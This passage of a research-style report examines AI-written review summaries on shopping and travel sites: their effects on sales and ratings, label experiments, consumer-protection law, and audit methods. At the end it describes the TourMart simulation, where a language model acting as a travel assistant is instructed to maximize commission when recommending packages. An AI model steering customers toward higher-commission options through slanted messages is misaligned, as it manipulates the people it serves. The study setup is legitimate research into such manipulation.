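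The Trip.com experiment has the stronger design. An experiment controls who sees the summary, so people who see one should otherwise be like those who don't, and a booking site can count its orders. Amazon chose which products got summaries. Wang and Wang treat that choice as unrelated to sales because sellers had no say in it, but Amazon may have started with products whose sales were about to grow anyway. Products with and without summaries had similar sales trends before August 2023, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

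Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so Wang and Wang inferred them from each product's sales rank, and a product can only rise in the rankings if another falls. Suppose two blenders each sell 100 units a month. After one gets a summary, its sales rise to 107 and the other's fall to 93. The first now sells 15% more than the second, although Amazon still sells 200 blenders. The estimate is therefore better evidence of which products people bought than of how much they bought in total. The same is true of the finding that products with suspected fake reviews climbed Amazon's rankings after the launch.

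One check does suggest that the summaries themselves made a difference. Shoppers click on a product before they see its summary, so summaries shouldn't directly affect clicks, and clicks didn't change significantly.

The gain was about 18% for search goods, which buyers can judge before they pay, and 10% for experience goods, though the difference is only marginally significant. The gain was smaller for experience goods even though their buyers depend more on other people's accounts. Wang and Wang suggest that a summary handles standard features well but can give only general guidance on matters of taste.

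The gain also varied with how many new reviews a product received each month. It was about 38% for products with none, 7% for those with around 390, and 12% for those with 5,000. Wang and Wang attribute the rise from 7% to 12% to information overload, because shoppers who face thousands of reviews need a summary most. But overload doesn't explain why products with no new reviews gained the most. Products that sell more also collect more reviews, so the number of reviews is partly a result of sales and can't cleanly explain them.

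### Ratings rose on Tripadvisor and fell on Ctrip

Two research teams have used guests' ratings to judge whether summaries help people choose a hotel, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality*, compared the same hotels on Tripadvisor, which introduced summaries in November 2023, and Expedia, which had none. After the launch, Tripadvisor's ratings rose relative to Expedia's and became less spread out, because fewer guests described an unsatisfactory stay. The improvement came from rooms, value, noise and service, most of which guests can't check before they arrive. It was larger at hotels travelers were less certain about. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the summaries matched people with hotels that suited them better.

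On Ctrip, a Chinese booking site in the same group as Trip.com, ratings instead fell and became more spread out once summaries appeared. Yujie Wang, Ziqiong Zhang and colleagues found this in a study of five cities, published in the August 2026 issue of *Tourism Management* and described by Nordqvist (2026) in *AI hotel review summaries may make booking easier*. Ctrip began introducing summaries in late 2023, in some cities earlier than in others, so the researchers could compare hotels in cities that already had the feature with hotels in cities that did not yet have it.

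The same team then ran a randomized experiment, in which people who read overly positive summaries expected more of their trip. The summaries had little effect on expectations about objective attributes, such as how far away the hotel was, and more effect on expectations about qualities a traveler has to experience, such as service.

The Ctrip team's explanation, that summaries raised guests' expectations and the stays then fell short, is plausible, but the two parts of the study don't fully establish it. The experiment measured expectations before a trip, not satisfaction after one. It showed that a positively slanted summary raises expectations, but not that Ctrip's own summaries were slanted. The study connects its two parts through expectation disconfirmation theory, which holds that people judge a service by comparing it with what they expected.

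### Why the ratings might disagree

Timing explains little, since both sites launched their summaries in late 2023. The research designs have different weaknesses. Comparing one hotel on two sites controls for changes at the hotel, such as a renovation, but not for other changes that Tripadvisor made in the same months. Comparing cities on Ctrip controls for changes to the site, such as a new version of the app, because they would affect every city. But a festival that crowds the hotels in one city could lower its ratings just as the summaries arrive, and with only five cities, one such coincidence could matter.

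The two sites' summaries may also differ. Ctrip's might be more flattering because it earns money from bookings, though the hotels that Which? investigated suggest that Tripadvisor's summaries can raise false hopes too. Nobody has compared the slant of the two sites with the same test.

A more basic problem is that a rating reflects both how good the stay was and how good the guest expected it to be. Imagine a summary that oversells a hotel's comfort but mentions that its rooms are noisy. Suppose 100 guests would have booked the hotel without the summary, and ten of them are light sleepers. After reading about the noise, those ten book somewhere quieter, and their ratings rise from two stars to four, which adds 0.2 stars to the average for all 100. But the overselling leads everyone to expect too much, which lowers every rating by 0.25 stars. The average falls by 0.05 stars, although ten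 guests had a better stay and nobody had a worse one.

Users may therefore be making better choices even though ratings on Ctrip are lower. Ratings on Tripadvisor may be higher without any improvement, because the people who write reviews may have changed.

### Who stops writing

*The Effect of Review Summary* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared 619 hotels in Texas, California and New York on Tripadvisor and Expedia, from three months before Tripadvisor launched its AI summaries to three months after. The number of monthly reviews on Tripadvisor fell by 18% relative to Expedia's, and the average rating rose by 0.056 stars. Reviews also became about 4% shorter, though the evidence for that is weaker.

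Strongly negative reviews fell the most. Their share of all reviews dropped by 1.2 percentage points, and by 2.1 points at hotels officially rated below four stars. *"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality* treats the drop in complaints as a sign that fewer guests had a bad stay. *The Effect of Review Summary* attributes it to substitution, where people see less need to write a review because the summary already covers what they would say.

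Substitution alone could produce all of these changes. Suppose 100 guests used to review a hotel each month, of whom 80 gave five stars, ten gave three and ten gave one, for an average of 4.40. After the launch, guests' stays are the same as before, but 13 of the five-star reviewers, two of the three-star reviewers and three of the one-star reviewers stop writing. The number of reviews falls by 18%, the average rises to 4.46 and the ratings become less spread out.

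Other results in *The Effect of Review Summary* are also consistent with substitution. The number of reviews fell by 21% where the summary was easy to read and by 14% where it was harder to read. It fell by 22% where the summary drew on many reviews and by 13% where it drew on few. In a separate comparison, guests' unprompted reviews fell by 11%, and reviews they wrote after a request fell by 7%. But a clear summary based on many reviews should also help people pick the right hotel, and *"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality* uses the same pattern as evidence of better matches.

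The two papers also differ on whether later reviews imitate the summaries. *The Effect of Review Summary* finds that reviews came to resemble the summaries in topic, tone and length, and says that this happened mainly among less experienced reviewers. But its topic estimates for the two groups are almost identical (0.006 and 0.005 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1), so the contrast between them is weak. *"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality* reports no imitation.

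The timing of the changes could help separate the explanations. Substitution can start on the day of the launch, because guests see the summary when they write a review. Better matching takes longer, because guests who arrive in the first few weeks will often have booked before the summary existed. An immediate jump in ratings would therefore make substitution the likelier cause, while a gradual rise as new bookings turned into stays would suggest better matching.

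Changes in who writes reviews can move ratings by this much. Tripadvisor has a program through which hotels ask their guests for reviews. According to HKUST Business Review, joining it raised a hotel's monthly reviews by 34.3% and its average rating by 0.151 stars, nearly three times the effect of the summaries. The extra reviews were vaguer and less helpful. A hotel that lost 18% of its reviews because of the summary could more than replace them by joining, but the next summary would be based on poorer reviews.

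### Fewer reviews in Singapore, more on Amazon

Nordqvist reports that a 2026 study of Tripadvisor in Singapore, published in *Decision Support Systems*, found a larger fall in new reviews, of 27.5%. Highly rated reviews fell the most. The content of reviews also changed in a different way, as the people who kept writing gave slightly lower ratings and wrote longer reviews about more specific topics. The number of reviews fell more steeply at lower-tier hotels, as it did in the United States.

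*Amplifying or Muting?* (Sun and Tong, 2026) compared women's sweaters on Amazon with and without summaries and found that those with summaries went on to receive more reviews, with no significant change in their ratings. The increase was larger where the information about a sweater was more controversial, perhaps because shoppers who disagree with a summary want to respond to it.

| Site | New reviews | Ratings | Reviews that people still wrote |
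|---|---|---|---|
| Tripadvisor, three US states | 18% fewer | 0.056 stars higher | Shorter, with fewer strong complaints |
| Tripadvisor, Singapore | 27.5% fewer | Slightly lower | Longer and more specific |
| Amazon, women's sweaters | More | No significant change | Not examined |

Amazon may have received more reviews simply because it sold more sweaters. If a summary raises sales by 16% and buyers are as likely as before to write a review, the number of reviews also rises by 16%. Dividing reviews by sales would show whether buyers had become more likely to write one. Sweater sales also depend on the season, so the comparison is fair only if sweaters without summaries follow the same seasonal pattern. Wang and Wang left seasonal clothing out of their sample to avoid such problems.

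Later summaries draw on new reviews, so a change in who writes reviews could feed back into the summaries. If unhappy guests stop writing, as they may have done in the United States, the next summary will be more positive even if the software summarizes reviews accurately, whereas it will be harsher if happy guests stop, as in Singapore. Disappointed guests on Ctrip could also make later summaries harsher, if those summaries include their complaints. Nordqvist points out that neither the Ctrip study nor the Singapore study followed this feedback loop over the long term.

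Reviewers may also try not to repeat what is in the summary. In *AI Summaries and Online Review Contributions*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied two Chinese travel platforms. When the summary covered only text, a larger share of reviewers added photos, and reviews without photos contained more new material. When the summary covered both text and photos, more people wrote text alone, and the photos that others posted were more original.

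This could help readers by telling them things the summary had missed. It could also make a persistent problem seem to disappear. Suppose 25 of a hotel's 200 annual reviewers mention thin walls, and the summary says so. The next year, another 25 would have mentioned the walls, but 15 of them leave the problem out because they assume everyone already knows. A rule that keeps only the most common themes might then drop the complaint, although the walls haven't changed. None of these studies has tested for this, but researchers could fairly easily look for it in a hotel's archived reviews and summaries.

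### First on the page or last

A platform chooses a summary's position as well as its content. Wang and colleagues' *First Impressions*, the experiment with summaries like Amazon's, shows how much the position matters. The table gives the change in likelihood of buying, on a five-point scale, for someone with an average starting opinion.

| Summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
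|---|---|---|
| Positive | Up 0.30 points | Up 0.21 points |
| Negative | Down 1.35 points | Down 0.56 points |

Purchase intent is about 1.65 points higher with a positive summary than with a negative one when the summary is at the top of the page, but only about three-quarters of a point higher when it is below the reviews. A platform that puts its summary first therefore has roughly twice as much to gain from softening it. The gap between the effects of praise and criticism may partly reflect people's initial opinions, since anyone who has just read a seller's description probably likes the product already and has little room to like it more.

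Customer reviews were about equally influential whether participants read them before or after the summary, so they could correct an impression that a summary had created. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, 77.5% of participants changed their opinion of the product after reading the reviews, compared with 53.8% after reading the summary. But participants had to read both, whereas Trip.com's users read fewer reviews when they had a summary. A summary at the top of a real page can therefore create shoppers' first impression and also make them less likely to read the reviews that could change it.

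Participants ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but the summary changed their opinions more than the reviews did in about 28%. A general warning to be skeptical of AI might not help much, because most participants already said they preferred the reviews.

The summaries in this experiment were more one-sided than most real ones, which tend to mix praise with criticism, so they probably influenced people more than a typical summary would. The products were all search goods. A hotel summary might have a larger effect, because travelers have less to check it against, or a smaller one, because they know that tastes differ.

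Wang and colleagues suggest placing the summary after several customer reviews, or linking each of its claims to the underlying reviews. Their participants also asked to see how the ratings were distributed.

### Persuasion, information or saved time

An increase in sales can't show whether summaries inform or mislead people, because either can raise sales. In the basic persuasion example, accurate summaries lead to more sales than no summary, and slanted summaries lead to even more. Summaries can also raise sales by saving time. A shopper who would have given up after reading 40 reviews may now buy the product, with the same understanding of it that the reviews would have given.

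The evidence suggests that information and saved time account for part of the increase. Trip.com's users responded best to objective summaries, and Amazon's gains were larger for search goods, whose features a summary can report accurately. Wang and Wang also found somewhat larger gains for products with higher ratings, which is consistent with summaries helping people identify good products. But that result is only marginally significant, and they didn't test whether summaries also reduced sales of poor products, as informative ones should. Ctrip's lower ratings are the best sign that persuasion also plays a part, although customers can make a better choice and still give a lower rating.

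An experiment with three groups could separate these effects. One group would see no summary, another would see a summary that researchers had checked against all the reviews, and the third would see the platform's own summary. Suppose it produced these results.

| What 1,000 visitors see | Bookings | Guests who regret booking | Satisfied guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Checked summary | 56 | 7 | 49 |
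| Platform's own summary | 60 | 15 | 45 |

The platform's summary raises bookings by ten. The checked summary would have produced six of those by informing people better and saving them time, and the other four come from slant. The platform could truthfully say that its summary leaves more people satisfied than no summary does, even though it causes more than twice as much regret as an accurate one.

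To fill in the last two columns, a platform would have to survey a random sample of guests, because those who volunteer a review may be a different group from one year to the next. It would also need to ask whether they would book the same hotel again, because their answer depends less on their expectations than a star rating does. The platform could check the answers against cancellations, refunds and bookings over the following year. A booking site already holds most of these records. Ctrip, for example, could link the summary each traveler saw to what that traveler did after the stay.

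Even summaries that inform buyers well could leave them worse off. *How AI-Generated Summaries of Reviews are Reshaping E-Commerce With Competing Retailers?* (2025) models competing retailers that sell to people who read such summaries. When shoppers fully trust the summaries and the cost of adopting them is moderate, society as a whole gains, but shoppers may lose because prices rise. For example, a summary might help a shopper find a better blender, but the shopper might pay more for the improvement than it is worth. Wang and Wang's main estimate wouldn't show this effect because it holds price constant.

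## Do labels and disclosure rules protect readers?

A platform can tell readers that an AI wrote a summary, how the software selects and weighs the reviews, or how the platform earns its money. The new labeling laws in the EU and China cover only the first of these, which tells readers the least about whether a summary is slanted. Older consumer law could protect readers better, but regulators have barely begun to apply it to summaries.

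### What each disclosure lets a reader work out

In the persuasion example, 30% of the shopping site's products are good. If a careful reader thinks the site is equally likely to praise only the good products or to praise everything, a praised product has a 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1), or 46%, chance of being good in that reader's view. This is just below the 50% that would justify buying.

| What the site discloses | What the reader now thinks | Chance that a praised product is good |
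|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The two policies are equally likely | 46% |
| An AI writes the summaries | The two policies are equally likely | 46% |
| The site earns commission | It is 80% likely to praise everything | 35% |
| The site earns only subscriptions | It is 20% likely to praise everything | 68% |
| The site praises only good products | No doubt remains | 100% |
| The site praises everything | No doubt remains | 30% |

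Labeling a summary as AI-written does not help readers judge whether it is slanted, because a platform can have its software write either slanted or fair summaries. If AI summaries reliably leaned one way, readers who saw the label could correct for it. But Tripadvisor's summaries may flatter hotels, while sellers on Amazon complain that its summaries are too negative.

Knowing how a site earns money helps readers adjust their judgment in the right direction, but the 80% and 20% are guesses. Two booking sites that both charge a 15% commission could write very different summaries. Details about particular sellers are more useful, because a traveler who learns that one hotel pays 18% and another pays 15% knows which one the site would favor if it favored either.

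The most helpful disclosure describes how the summary is made. Suppose the site that sells the high chair says its summaries mention only themes found in at least 5% of reviews. If a summary of 300 reviews doesn't mention the harness, a parent will know that as many as 14 reviewers may still have complained about it, and can search the reviews for "harness". A vaguer statement, such as "we summarize common themes", would give the parent only a hint that rare dangers may be missing.

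Even a precise disclosure of a site's slant doesn't make its summaries accurate. Readers who know that a site praises 3/7 of its bad products still can't tell which of the praised products are bad, and naive readers won't allow for the slant. Quan and Shen similarly conclude that "disclosure alone may not solve the problem".

### An experiment with labels on a car site

*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, provides the best evidence on AI labels for review summaries. They worked with a leading online car marketplace in Asia from November 2024 to August 2025, and randomly assigned 152,634 users to seven groups of about 22,000. The average car on the site cost about $62,000. Shoppers typically look at a car's page, request a dealer appointment and then decide whether to buy.

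One group saw no summary. The other six saw either a balanced summary, which covered strengths and weaknesses, or a positive-only one. Each kind came with an "AI-Generated" label, a "Human Editor-Generated" label or no label. One balanced summary praised a vehicle's spacious interior and comfortable ride, then warned that it was expensive to buy and maintain and hard to park in the city. According to Choi and colleagues, Amazon uses balanced summaries with an AI label, Apple's App Store uses balanced ones without a label, and the car retailer CarMax uses positive-only ones without a label.

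| Summary | Label | Appointments | Coefficient | Purchases | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,741 | Not in the model | 60 | Not in the model |
| Balanced | None | 1,752 | Baseline | 70 | Baseline |
| Balanced | Human | 1,709 | −0.019 | 97 | +0.085 |
| Balanced | AI | 2,164 | +0.089 | 38 | −0.204 |
| Positive-only | None | 1,934 | +0.041 | 85 | +0.040 |
| Positive-only | Human | 1,905 | +0.031 | 110 | +0.129 |
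| Positive-only | AI | 1,768 | −0.007 | 87 | +0.057 |

The coefficients come from a probit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, and have to be converted into probabilities. Shoppers who saw an unlabeled balanced summary requested an appointment for about 2.5% of the cars they looked at. A coefficient of +0.089 corresponds to an increase to about 3.1%. These shoppers bought about one in every thousand cars they looked at, and a coefficient of −0.204 corresponds to a drop to about one in two thousand.

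On balanced summaries, then, the AI label raised appointments and roughly halved purchases. Choi and colleagues call this the "AI disclosure paradox".

Removing the weaknesses from an unlabeled summary also raised appointments, but it had no detectable effect on purchases. This is weak evidence that slanted summaries don't increase car sales, because there were so few purchases that the estimate of +0.040 is compatible with anything from about 18% fewer sales to about 60% more.

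Choi and colleagues also conclude that an AI label on a positive-only summary reduces appointments but increases purchases. The table shows the drop in appointments but not the increase in purchases, at least when the same summary is compared with and without the label, because 87 purchases are hardly different from 85. The AI-labeled positive-only summary did lead to many more purchases than the AI-labeled balanced one, which led to 38, but that comparison shows the effect of removing the weaknesses.

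The slides use two different numberings for the groups. Group 3 is the AI-labeled balanced summary on the design slide but the human-labeled one in the results table, where Group 1 is the group without a summary. Anyone who uses the design slide's numbers to read the results table will attribute the human label's results to the AI label.

Holtz doubted that the paradox is a general effect, because it rests on only a couple of the groups, and warned that with so many comparisons some will look significant by chance. With ten coefficients, a cautious reader might require a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The two main results, which are the effects of the AI label on balanced summaries, meet that stricter standard, but the increase in purchases from a human label on positive-only summaries does not.

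Holtz also asked whether the analysis should allow for similarities among people who looked at the same car. They presumably read about the same weaknesses, so a few popular models with unusual faults could account for much of the result. Holtz then suggested estimating the effect of each feature instead of each group. We can do this roughly by adding up the purchases for both kinds of summary, which gives 125 with the AI label, 155 with no label and 207 with the human label. The gap between 125 and 155 could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that AI labels reduce purchases in general.

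### Are fewer sales a harm?

The title of Choi and colleagues' paper says that disclosure "backfires". This is true for a platform that loses sales, but whether shoppers lose anything depends on why they didn't buy.

Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers take an AI's account of both strengths and weaknesses more seriously because they believe it has systematically processed a large number of reviews. The strengths persuade them to visit a dealer, but the weaknesses matter more when they are about to spend $62,000.

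If so, the label may have helped some of the people who didn't buy to avoid a car that was too big for their street. In the persuasion example, too, accurate summaries sell less than slanted ones but leave buyers better off. In Peitz and Sobolev's model, a rule requiring honest advice never hurts buyers.

Other results fit this explanation less well. The label reduced purchases more for cars with higher ratings. Choi and colleagues estimate that the label's coefficient is about 0.23 lower for a car rated 4.8 stars than for one rated 4.0, a difference larger than the average effect. If the label mainly helped people avoid bad cars, it should have reduced purchases of low-rated cars the most. But a highly rated car can still be wrong for a particular driver.

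The label may also have made the weaknesses seem better supported than they were. The cars people looked at had only 64 reviews on average, so a shopper who assumed the AI had summarized thousands would have given too much weight to a complaint about parking.

The extra appointments also meant that more dealers and shoppers spent time on visits that didn't lead to a sale. There were 25 appointments for every purchase with an unlabeled balanced summary, and 57 with the AI label. Some of those visits may still have been worthwhile, since a visit is a good way to find out that a car doesn't suit.

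The experiment measured appointments and purchases, but not whether buyers liked their cars or whether people who didn't buy got the same model elsewhere. A survey six months later could have collected this information. Without it, the drop from 70 purchases to 38 is a loss for the platform, but its effect on everyone else is unknown.

A label can also change how much a platform gains by leaving weaknesses out of its summaries. Without a label, removing the weaknesses raised purchases from 70 to 85. With an AI label, it raised them from 38 to 87. A law that required the label but not the weaknesses would therefore give this site a stronger reason to publish only praise, though the counts are too small to say how much stronger. The site could also drop its summaries altogether, since the group that saw none made 60 purchases, more than the 38 made by the group that saw labeled summaries with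 weaknesses.

Purchases were highest when a positive-only summary was credited to a human editor. According to Holtz, the labeled and unlabeled balanced summaries were otherwise identical, so the AI and human labels can't both have been fully accurate. A site that credited an AI's work to a person to gain those sales would deceive customers about authorship as well as omit the product's weaknesses. Choi and colleagues recommend further research on a mixed label, such as "AI-generated and human editor-curated", which would be accurate only if an editor had actually curated the summary.

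AI labels don't always change how people respond. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), which is mainly about public debate, found what its title states. Readers may judge an argument on its merits whoever wrote it, but with a summary, they have to trust someone else's reading of the reviews.

### What the laws cover

The table gives the position in December 2026. "Slanted summary" here means one that misrepresents genuine reviews, with no fake reviews involved.

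| Law | Must readers learn that an AI wrote it? | Must the site explain its method? | Must the site disclose payment? | Does it cover a slanted summary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on deception | No general duty | No general duty | If hiding it would mislead | Probably, if the slant affects choices |
| US rule on reviews | No | No | Only for company insiders | Probably not, if the reviews stay visible |
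| UK law on reviews | No specific duty | In outline | Yes | Yes, on its most natural reading |
| EU consumer law | No specific duty | Only how it checks that reviewers are real | For paid places in search results | Probably |
| EU AI Act | Usually only through a machine-readable mark | No | No | No |
| China's labeling measures | Yes | No | No | No |

### The United States

American law has no general requirement to label AI content. The main protection for readers is the ban on deceptive business practices in the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which the FTC enforces. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone, so it could act against a slanted summary without finding out whether the owner's aims or the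 software caused the slant.

A slanted summary could meet this test. A parent who reads in a summary that customers find a high chair "sturdy and safe", when six reviews describe a failed harness, has probably been misled about something important. The site would reply that the six reviews were one click away. Fashion Nova, an online clothing retailer, didn't have that defense when the FTC accused it of automatically holding back reviews with fewer than four stars. The company paid $4.2 million to settle the case in 2022.

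The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) bans fake reviews, payment for positive or negative reviews, company-run review sites posing as independent, and "certain review suppression practices". The suppression provision covers threats against reviewers and businesses that hide negative reviews while implying that they show most or all reviews. A summary that leaves out a complaint doesn't hide the review that contains it, so the provision probably doesn't apply, though it could if the site also removed the review.

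The FTC's rule requires disclosures only about company insiders, according to the agency's questions and answers, although hiding other commercial ties could still violate the FTC Act. Shoppers can't sue under the rule, so they depend on the agency to enforce it.

The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) are more directly relevant. They advise advertisers not to edit, organize or suppress reviews of their own products in ways that distort what customers think. This would cover a retailer whose summary made its own-brand batteries sound better than customers said they were, but it applies less clearly to a marketplace that summarizes reviews of other companies' batteries. The Guides also lack the force of law, so the FTC would still have to show deception under the FTC Act.

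The FTC has focused its enforcement of the 2024 rule on fake reviews. In its *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), the FTC asks the recipient to describe the specific steps it will take to comply. The agency appears not to have brought a case over an AI summary of genuine reviews.

### The United Kingdom

British law comes closest to addressing slanted summaries directly. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans businesses from publishing reviews, or information derived from reviews, in a misleading way. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces the ban, lists "overall summaries" as an example of such information in its guidance *Fake reviews* (2025), and its *Short guide for businesses* (2025) also names review summaries.

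*Fake consumer reviews*, from Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, says that misleading publication includes giving positive reviews more prominence than negative ones, "or vice versa". The ban could therefore also protect a seller whose cosmetic bag has received an unfairly harsh summary. The CMA adds that publication can mislead by omitting important information or by what it highlights. It also says that the practices on the banned list are automatically unfair, so a site couldn't defend itself by arguing that the slant changed nobody's decision.

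Some doubt remains because the CMA's examples of cherry-picking concern the reviews a site displays, not summaries of them. The guidance mentions "AI-generated review summaries" when it tells sites to correct them after finding fake reviews. It doesn't say how far a summary may depart from genuine reviews before it becomes misleading, or whether a summary of the most common themes may leave out a rare danger. A court could reasonably conclude that readers expect a summary to leave things out, but don't expect it to call a hotel "spotless" when guests report raw chicken and birds in the food.

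The law also requires sites to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent misleading summaries. The CMA expects them to assess the risk, look for problems, investigate reports and regularly check whether their measures work. Small firms can't avoid this by citing a lack of resources. The CMA's guidance says that sites shouldn't rely on users, especially consumers, to police misleading information. That weakens Tripadvisor's reply to *Which?* that travelers have the common sense to check its AI summaries against the reviews.

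The guidance also covers old reviews. If a product has changed enough to give customers a materially different experience, reviews from before the change may mislead, and the site may need to treat them differently. A site that summarized three years of reviews for the hotel whose kitchen went wrong three months ago might therefore face legal trouble, even if the summary represented those reviews perfectly.

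UK guidance also requires more useful disclosures than an AI label. *Reviews*, the CMA's guidance for online review sites, tells them to explain how they collect and check reviews and to clearly disclose any commercial relationships with the businesses they list. Sites must also publish their approach to review information, which includes summaries. But a site could probably satisfy this with a short statement that wouldn't tell the parent about the 5% threshold.

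Chat assistants face the same general standards. When Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK in November, the CMA (2026) responded that consumer law applies to AI products like any others. Companies must describe these products clearly to consumers and must not omit key information.

The CMA has started to enforce the ban. In March 2026 it opened investigations into Autotrader, Feefo, Dignity, Just Eat and Pasta Evangelists, according to its *Fake and misleading reviews*. Autotrader, a car marketplace, allegedly failed to publish some one-star reviews that Feefo had moderated, or to count them in its star ratings, according to the law firm TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews*. If so, an AI summary of the published reviews would be too positive even if it reflected them accurately.

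The case against Just Eat, a food-delivery company, may matter more for AI summaries. The CMA is examining whether the company's rating system inflated the scores of some restaurants and grocers. A decision against Just Eat would show that a site can break the law by how it combines reviews, even if it hides none of them.

According to *CMA launches 5 x investigations into fake and misleading review practices*, by the law firm RPC, the CMA was still gathering evidence and expected to give updates in September 2026. An investigation doesn't mean a company has done anything wrong. In October, Cochrane (2026) reported in *Direct consumer enforcement* that the CMA had opened 20 investigations under its new powers. Since April, it had settled seven and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines. Those totals cover all kinds of consumer cases, including parking and driving lessons.

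### The European Union

Two bodies of EU law apply to review summaries. The older is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, whose rules on reviews have applied since May 2022. Companies that show reviews must say whether and how they check that reviewers bought or used the product. The directive also bans companies from misrepresenting consumer reviews to promote products.

A summary that turned mixed reviews into praise would seem to misrepresent them. But the words "in order to promote" may require a regulator to show what the site was trying to do, which is hard when a rule that picks the most common comments could have produced the same text. The directive's general ban on misleading practices doesn't depend on the company's purpose, though the regulator must still show that the summary was likely to affect consumers' decisions.

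The transparency rules in Article 50 of the newer law, the AI Act, have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that AI-generated summaries of text need a machine-readable mark showing that they are artificial. The system's provider must also make a detection tool available. A traveler who reads a hotel summary may see no label and would have to use the tool to find the mark.

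Choi and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence about this duty because their shoppers could see the label. A European car site could comply with the marking rule without showing anyone the words "AI-Generated".

The AI Act requires a visible label on AI-generated text only if the text informs the public about matters of public interest and no responsible editor has reviewed it. The guidelines exclude ordinary advertising and product descriptions, unless they make claims about subjects such as health or consumer safety. A review summary that mentions a blender's noise probably needs no visible label, but one that mentions food poisoning at a hotel might. If so, a site that wanted to avoid the label would have a small extra reason to leave out the food poisoning.

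The marking rule doesn't cover software that only selects or ranks existing content, or output as short as a single word. A page could display three glowing quotations from a hotel's 200 reviews, or Tripadvisor's one-word verdict "Immaculate", without a mark, though either could mislead a traveler as much as a paragraph could.

Providers of chat assistants must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Someone asking Tripadvisor's Ollie about food poisoning at a hotel would learn that Ollie is an AI, but not that its answer might come from another hotel's reviews.

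None of these duties requires a summary to be accurate. The guidelines say that a mark or label should not affect whether content is legal under other laws. A site therefore can't use its AI label as a defense against a claim that the summary misled people, and leaving the label off doesn't make an accurate summary misleading.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave generators already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, which now applies to both old and new systems. Large companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and smaller companies up to whichever is lower. According to the European Commission, national authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. The last deadline passed only days ago, and there appears to have been no action against a review summary.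 The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the law differently.

### China

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has required online services to label AI-generated content both explicitly and implicitly since September 2025, according to Choi and colleagues. An explicit label is one users can notice, such as a line of text, and an implicit label is information embedded in the file. The explicit label is much closer to what Choi and colleagues tested than the EU's machine-readable mark is.

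The measures cover where content comes from, but not whether it accurately reflects its sources. A booking site such as Ctrip could label every summary correctly and still lead guests to expect too much of their hotels. No reported enforcement action appears to have involved a review summary.

Researchers could use the start date to study the effect of visible labels outside an experiment. If Ctrip began labeling its summaries in September 2025 and Trip.com, in the same group, didn't, they could compare how bookings, cancellations and guest ratings changed on the two sites. The car experiment lacks figures on cancellations and ratings, which would help show whether people put off by a label had avoided a bad stay or missed a good one.

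## How can an outsider check whether a summary is slanted?

A regulator or consumer group that wants to challenge a summary needs evidence that it misleads people. An auditor has to check what the summary states, what it leaves out and how it affects people's choices. A difference in sentiment between the summary and its reviews isn't enough, because a fair summary can score well above the reviews' average.

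### Four tests for one hotel

Suppose a hotel has 200 reviews. Guests praise the location in 110 of them, the staff in 80 and the breakfast in 50. They complain about noise from a nightclub in 70 and slow Wi-Fi in 50, and five guests report a loose balcony railing. The platform's summary is "Guests love the central location, friendly staff and generous breakfast."

| Test | What the auditor checks | Result |
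|---|---|---|
| Support | Whether reviews back each statement | Pass, because reviews back all three |
| Proportion | Whether praise and complaints get their fair share | Fail, because the reviews contain 240 mentions of praise and 125 complaints, but the summary contains only praise |
| Hazards | Whether the summary mentions serious dangers, however rare | Fail, because it omits the railing |
| Choices | Whether readers choose as well as they would with the full reviews | Fail, if light sleepers book the hotel |

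The support test is easy to pass, since almost every hotel has guests who liked something. It should be stricter for broader claims. A few reviews can support "some guests slept well", but "the hotel is quiet" is supported only if most guests who mention noise agree.

An auditor using the proportion test has to decide whether to count distinct opinions or every mention of them. *Less Is More?* (2025) counts each distinct opinion once, like the measure of positive lean described earlier. The invented hotel has three distinct merits and three distinct faults, but its reviews mention merits about twice as often as faults. A summary with two merits and one fault would match the ratio of mentions but look too positive if each distinct opinion were counted once.

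Suppose the platform changes the summary to mention the nightclub noise instead of the breakfast. The summary now has the right proportion of mentions but still omits the railing. The auditor should therefore decide, before reading any summaries, which hazards count and how many reports each needs before a summary must mention it. Otherwise a determined critic could find a damning omission in almost any summary.

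To test how the summary affects choices, the auditor could ask 200 travelers to pick between this hotel and a quieter one at the same price. A random half would read the summary, and the other half would read all the reviews. Suppose each group includes 30 light sleepers, and 26 of them choose the quieter hotel after reading the reviews but only 10 do so after reading the summary. The summary would then have led 16 of every 100 travelers to a worse choice. Even a fair summary might lead to slightly worse choices than the full reviews, so a third group should read a carefully checked summary of the same length.

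Wang and colleagues registered their plan for the Amazon-style experiment before collecting data. Doing the same would stop an auditor from picking the most damaging result afterward.

### How TourMart holds the trip constant

Bookings can rise because an assistant finds people better trips or because it sells the same trips more aggressively. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) simulates a travel site to measure the effect of the sales message separately from the effect of better trips.

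The simulation creates small markets with three to five hotels, two or three airlines and three to six travelers, each with a budget and preferences. It combines hotels and flights into packages that pay the site different commissions. A language model acts as the site's assistant, with instructions to maximize commission, and recommends a package to each traveler with a short message.

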